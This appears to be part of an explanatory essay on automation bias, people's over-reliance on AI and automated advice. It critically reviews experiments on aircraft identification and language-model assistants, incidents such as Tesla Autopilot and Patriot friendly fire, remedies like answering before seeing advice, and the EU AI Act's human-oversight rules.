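*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a larger experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

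Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Random advice contradicts only about half of people's first answers, so if participants rarely changed an answer the adviser agreed with, they gave way in about 46 percent of disagreements. They changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

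Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a little background in AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that beginners know enough to feel confident about AI but too little to recognise its limits.

If that is right, a short course on AI could make people more biased. But three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that ran up to 0.86, so the estimate for the highest scorers depends on few people and on the shape of the fitted curve. The percentages also count changes to right and wrong answers alike. Participants had correctly identified only 53 percent of the practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, so accepting a second opinion was often reasonable.

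A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), counted wrong advice separately. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last row of the table covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, and adjusts for several differences between the groups.

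| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Year surveyed | 2025 | 2022 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Average score for AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Changed to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The true gap between the cadets and the public may be wider. There were only two possible answers, so people could switch to the wrong one only if their first answer was right. If the practice scores are a fair guide to how often first answers were right, the AI's wrong advice changed about 11 percent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 percent of the public's.

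The researchers think West Point's training, which includes AI, may explain the difference. That is possible, but the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, and people who can see the right answer need advice less. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but a score based on five aircraft is a crude measure of skill. ChatGPT also appeared between the two surveys, so the cadets had more chance to learn from experience that AI makes mistakes.

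The paper's other main finding, that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, is probably a misinterpretation. The 45 percent is a share of all trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them, so taken literally the figure would mean that people rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count probably includes people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

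### Driver assistance and air defence

In a 2024 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. Their example for users is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay ready to take over. After testing it in 2016, the company's president wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

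The US road safety regulator later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update came with no training, and four months later the regulator began investigating whether it had worked.

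Kahn and colleagues conclude that harm becomes more likely as the gap widens between what drivers think the car can do and what it can do. That is plausible, but the president presumably knew Autopilot's limits better than almost anyone, so his email suggests that knowledge alone may not keep a driver's attention on the road. The crashes also fit automation complacency better than automation bias, because Autopilot drives the car rather than advising the driver.

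One comparison of organisations covers two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify incoming aircraft and missiles and fire on them automatically while a person supervises. The Army made automatic firing Patriot's default, and critics said its training relied on rote drills. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units mistook two coalition aircraft for enemies, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had the decision and made a commission error by confirming a wrong identification.

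The Navy taught Aegis crews to question their equipment and rely more on their own judgement. In 1988 one of these crews, aboard the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. People also made a fatal mistake at Überlingen when the computer was right.

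Kahn and colleagues read the two cases as evidence that an organisation's rules can lead people to rely on the machine more or less, and that neither policy is safe in every situation. The comparison illustrates this but can't establish it, because the incidents happened 15 years apart in different conflicts. The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian vessels at the time, so its crew might have misread the display under the Army's rules too.

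Their paper also attributes the British Post Office scandal partly to automation bias. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran post office branches. But the public inquiry reported in 2025 that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was accurate. An organisation may defend its computer system to protect itself, and teaching staff about automation bias would not stop that.

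### Wrong answers from language models

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with the help of an assistant called Theta. They were right 67 percent of the time when Theta was right, and 25 percent when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong, they spent about eight seconds less on each question, asked fewer follow-up questions and felt slightly more confident in their answers.

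These figures don't show how many errors Theta caused. Some questions may have had a tempting wrong answer that people would have chosen without Theta. If so, Theta confirmed their intuition, which would explain why they felt more confident and checked less.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a comparison between people who saw an AI model's two leading answers and people who had no help. It used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, 76 of which the model had got wrong. Participants who saw the answers adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was correct and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the answers helped them on the questions the model got right but brought no significant benefit on the rest.

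Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 29 percent of the time. A pilot who disbelieves a false engine-fire warning can make the right decision by leaving the engine running, but someone who disbelieves a chatbot's answer to a hard question still has to find the correct answer.

People can go wrong in more ways when they use a model for longer tasks. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in a model's responses. Participants had the model and a search engine beside the task on their screen. The researchers logged what participants did and examined how much the misinformation influenced the work they submitted.

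According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the experiment's 77 participants took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who relied most on the model tended to start without reading the task carefully, return to the model repeatedly and paste in whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over the misinformation but then accepted it. Those who relied least on the model read the task closely and looked for specific details in the material.

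These patterns resemble the click records from Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule experiment, in which some students also skipped the evidence. They may also be more useful to employers than a survey, because software can record whether someone opened the source document. But people who paste whole paragraphs may be less interested in the task, so blocking pasting wouldn't necessarily make them read more carefully.

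Studies disagree on how much AI assistants affect the security of code. In a 2023 paper, Neil Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Another study that year, by Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues, found only a small effect on security among student programmers. Both used assistants far weaker than today's, so they are weak evidence of how often current models introduce security flaws. The false confidence in the first study may be the more lasting concern, since a programmer who believes the code is secure has little reason to test it.

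Programmers have an advantage over most other users because they can run the code. A good set of tests works somewhat like a second instrument in a cockpit. The tests give less protection if the same model wrote both them and the program, because both can contain the same misunderstanding of what the program should do.

### Which remedies work on AI advice?

Airlines teach pilots to have a rough figure in mind before accepting the computer's. The closest equivalent for AI advice is to make people decide before they see it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar methods, a delay and a button for requesting the advice, in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants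 people to enjoy its product has a reason not to use them.

Answering before seeing the advice gives people limited protection against automation bias if they aren't sure of their answer. Everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment answered first, yet they still switched to the advice in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed with them. In mammography, searching the images before seeing the computer's marks reduced missed cancers overall but made readers ignore more of the correct marks.

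Asking people for a first answer is harder when the task is to write a report. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) instead tested prompts that made people think about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Some participants got a prompt about the plan's assumptions, some got "what if" questions, and others got both or neither. Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, but neither differed significantly from having no prompt.

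The group with the assumptions prompt also had the lowest rate of under-reliance, but its feedback on the AI's work was the least accurate after statistical adjustment. These results are hard to reconcile, because people who make fewer errors of both kinds should be more accurate. For now, the experiment is weak evidence for any of the prompts.

Withholding the AI's verdict has shown more promise. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people judge whether statements were true, in cases where the AI had relatively low confidence. When the AI's verdict was correct, people who saw only its search results and selected evidence were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent without help. When the verdict was wrong, seeing the evidence did not significantly reduce their accuracy. Other kinds of help improved accuracy more when the AI was right but reduced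 it more when the AI was wrong, so they produced no overall gain.

Showing people the evidence an AI found without its verdict is like giving pilots a status display instead of a command display, a difference Sarter and Schroeder tested with icing. People then draw their own conclusions, which can help when the AI finds a useful document but misreads it. But an AI can also select one-sided evidence, so people would still need a way to look for what it left out. Reading the evidence also takes time, so this is a poor remedy for decisions that people have to make in seconds.

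Explanations have had mixed results. They had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong. A language model can write a persuasive explanation for a false claim as easily as for a true one, so the explanation may give people no new reason to doubt a false claim.

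Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. This fits the earlier formula, in which a check is worthwhile if its expected benefit outweighs the effort it takes. An explanation that points to the exact sentence in a contract reduces that effort because the reader can go straight to it, while a page of general reasoning may increase it.

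General warnings seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists a randomised trial that found, according to its title, that "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". These warnings appear beside right and wrong answers alike, as did Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which also failed.

A confidence display, which helped pilots in the icing experiment, avoids this weakness because it varies from one answer to the next. One way to produce such a signal for a language model is to ask it the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. This method, called semantic entropy, can expose made-up answers that change between attempts, but not a false answer that the model repeats every time.

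Employers could also insert known errors into AI output and record who catches them. Airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners looking for weapons they would otherwise almost never see. Practice with one kind of failure did little to help Bahner and colleagues' students catch another, so employers would need to plant omissions as well as false statements. They would also need to correct both before anyone used the work.

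### When do people and AI do better together?

Reducing over-reliance does not guarantee better decisions. In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

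Adding an AI tended to improve people's results when they were better than the AI to begin with, but adding people tended to worsen the AI's results when the AI was better. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a person overrules 15 of its answers. Five of those were wrong, which is half of the AI's errors, and the person corrects four of them. The other ten were right, and the person replaces them all with wrong ones. The score falls from 90 to 84 (90 + 4 − 10).

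Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between options, though few of the experiments studied creation. On average, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. That is a reason for caution about the successful confidence display in the icing experiment, though a particular design may still help even if the average effect across many designs is not significant.

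The meta-analysis covered experiments published up to mid-2023, so most of them tested AI systems much weaker than today's. As AI improves, it will be better than people at more tasks. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found holds, human reviewers will lower the average score on those tasks. Organisations may still want a reviewer to catch rare and very serious errors. They would then need to judge the reviewer on those errors, because useful oversight could look worthless when measured by average accuracy.

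Later experiments, including the 2025 one on judging statements and the 2026 one with 122 hard questions, have tried letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and giving people the rest. People then have fewer chances to replace the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, but they are left with the hardest cases and get little experience of the easy ones, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

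Some participants in the 2026 experiment answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. They showed no sign of the same over-reliance, but they were only about as accurate as people who had no help.

### What the European AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, asylum and criminal justice. Under *Article 14*, the companies that supply a system must enable the people who oversee it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system.

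In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), generally exempts systems already in use before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. It has separate rules for systems used by public authorities.

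For AI systems more generally, providers and the organisations that use them must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Under the amended law, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An airline, by contrast, can't let a pilot fly an airliner just because it has supported the pilot's training.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn that providers may treat the duty on automation bias as a requirement to notify people that the bias exists. The airline evidence supports their concern. Even explaining the bias to pilots in training brought no measurable benefit, so a notice would probably do no better.

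The Act also places the explicit duty on the provider, although the organisation using the system controls many of the causes of automation bias, such as workload, staffing and training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's requirement for competent and well-supported overseers should oblige that organisation to act too. This seems sensible, since a provider can design a clear screen but can't stop an employer from giving each reviewer 300 cases a day.

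Enforcement will be difficult because a single bad decision can't show that a reviewer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine records of how people made decisions, including how long they took. Very short times would be good evidence that nobody checked, but little can be concluded from longer ones because people can check and still miss an error. The pilots at Melbourne carried out some of their checks, and several of Manzey and colleagues' students opened every reading they needed.

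Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that its provider considers fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 percent of men's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, a ratio of 75 percent, so it fails the test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer might reasonably judge the choices fair. If the reviewer accepts the list, nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether the reviewer used good judgement or showed automation bias.

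Laux and Ruschemeier point out that pressure to avoid automation bias could lead reviewers to reject good AI output, which may harm the applicants or citizens concerned. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, objects more broadly that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all.

The Act is stronger than these objections suggest in one respect, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". Regulators could ask for evidence that typical reviewers catch planted errors and still accept correct output. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the Act already requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though it allows exceptions for police and border control. Separate checks should give more protection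 than two people looking at the same screen.

### Where the comparison with pilots weakens

An airline pilot can usually check automated advice against another instrument to establish a definite fact. Someone who asks a language model to summarise a long report can check the summary against the report, but doing so properly may take as long as writing the summary themselves. Someone who asks for a business strategy has nothing comparable to check it against. Even a web search may not provide an independent check, because another model may have written the text it finds.

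Omission errors are especially hard to catch in this kind of work. A pilot can check the oil pressure gauge whether or not the alerting system reports a problem, but nothing in a summary shows that an important objection has been left out. To notice the omission, a reader would have to know the original well enough not to need the summary.

A cockpit alert also typically makes only one claim, while a model's report may make dozens. If each of 60 claims has a 99 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the report has about a 45 percent chance of at least one error. The claims may all be equally well written, so readers can't tell from the style which one is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* cites research in which several people considered a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

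Language models also change much faster than aircraft. Suppose someone asks a model ten questions every working day, and its maker replaces it after three months, or about 650 questions. If the model makes a serious error an average of once per 1,000 answers, that person has about a 52 percent chance of seeing none before the replacement. The new model may be more accurate overall but worse at a particular task, so experience with the old one can lead the user to trust the new one too much or too little.

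Pilots learn about a new aircraft in a simulator and must pass a test. Most people who use AI at work need no licence, and no examiner checks how they handle a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about drivers, who may receive new automated features overnight with only written notes. Requiring a licence to use a chatbot would be excessive for most purposes, but an employer could reasonably test people who use one to decide on benefits or asylum claims.

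The person relying on the advice may also be less affected when it is wrong. Pilots who accept a bad route endanger themselves, but an official who accepts a wrong risk score harms someone else, such as a person wrongly accused of fraud. Accountability might therefore reduce overreliance more among officials than it did among pilots. Officials would have to answer for rejecting good advice as well as accepting bad advice, or they could protect themselves by always agreeing with the computer or always overruling it.

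Office users have some advantages over airline crews. Most office decisions can wait for a second opinion, whereas a crew with a terrain alarm sounding has only seconds to respond. Employers and hospitals can also run experiments that no airline could. They can randomly assign staff to different versions of the same tool, plant harmless errors in the output and measure within weeks which version helps people catch them.
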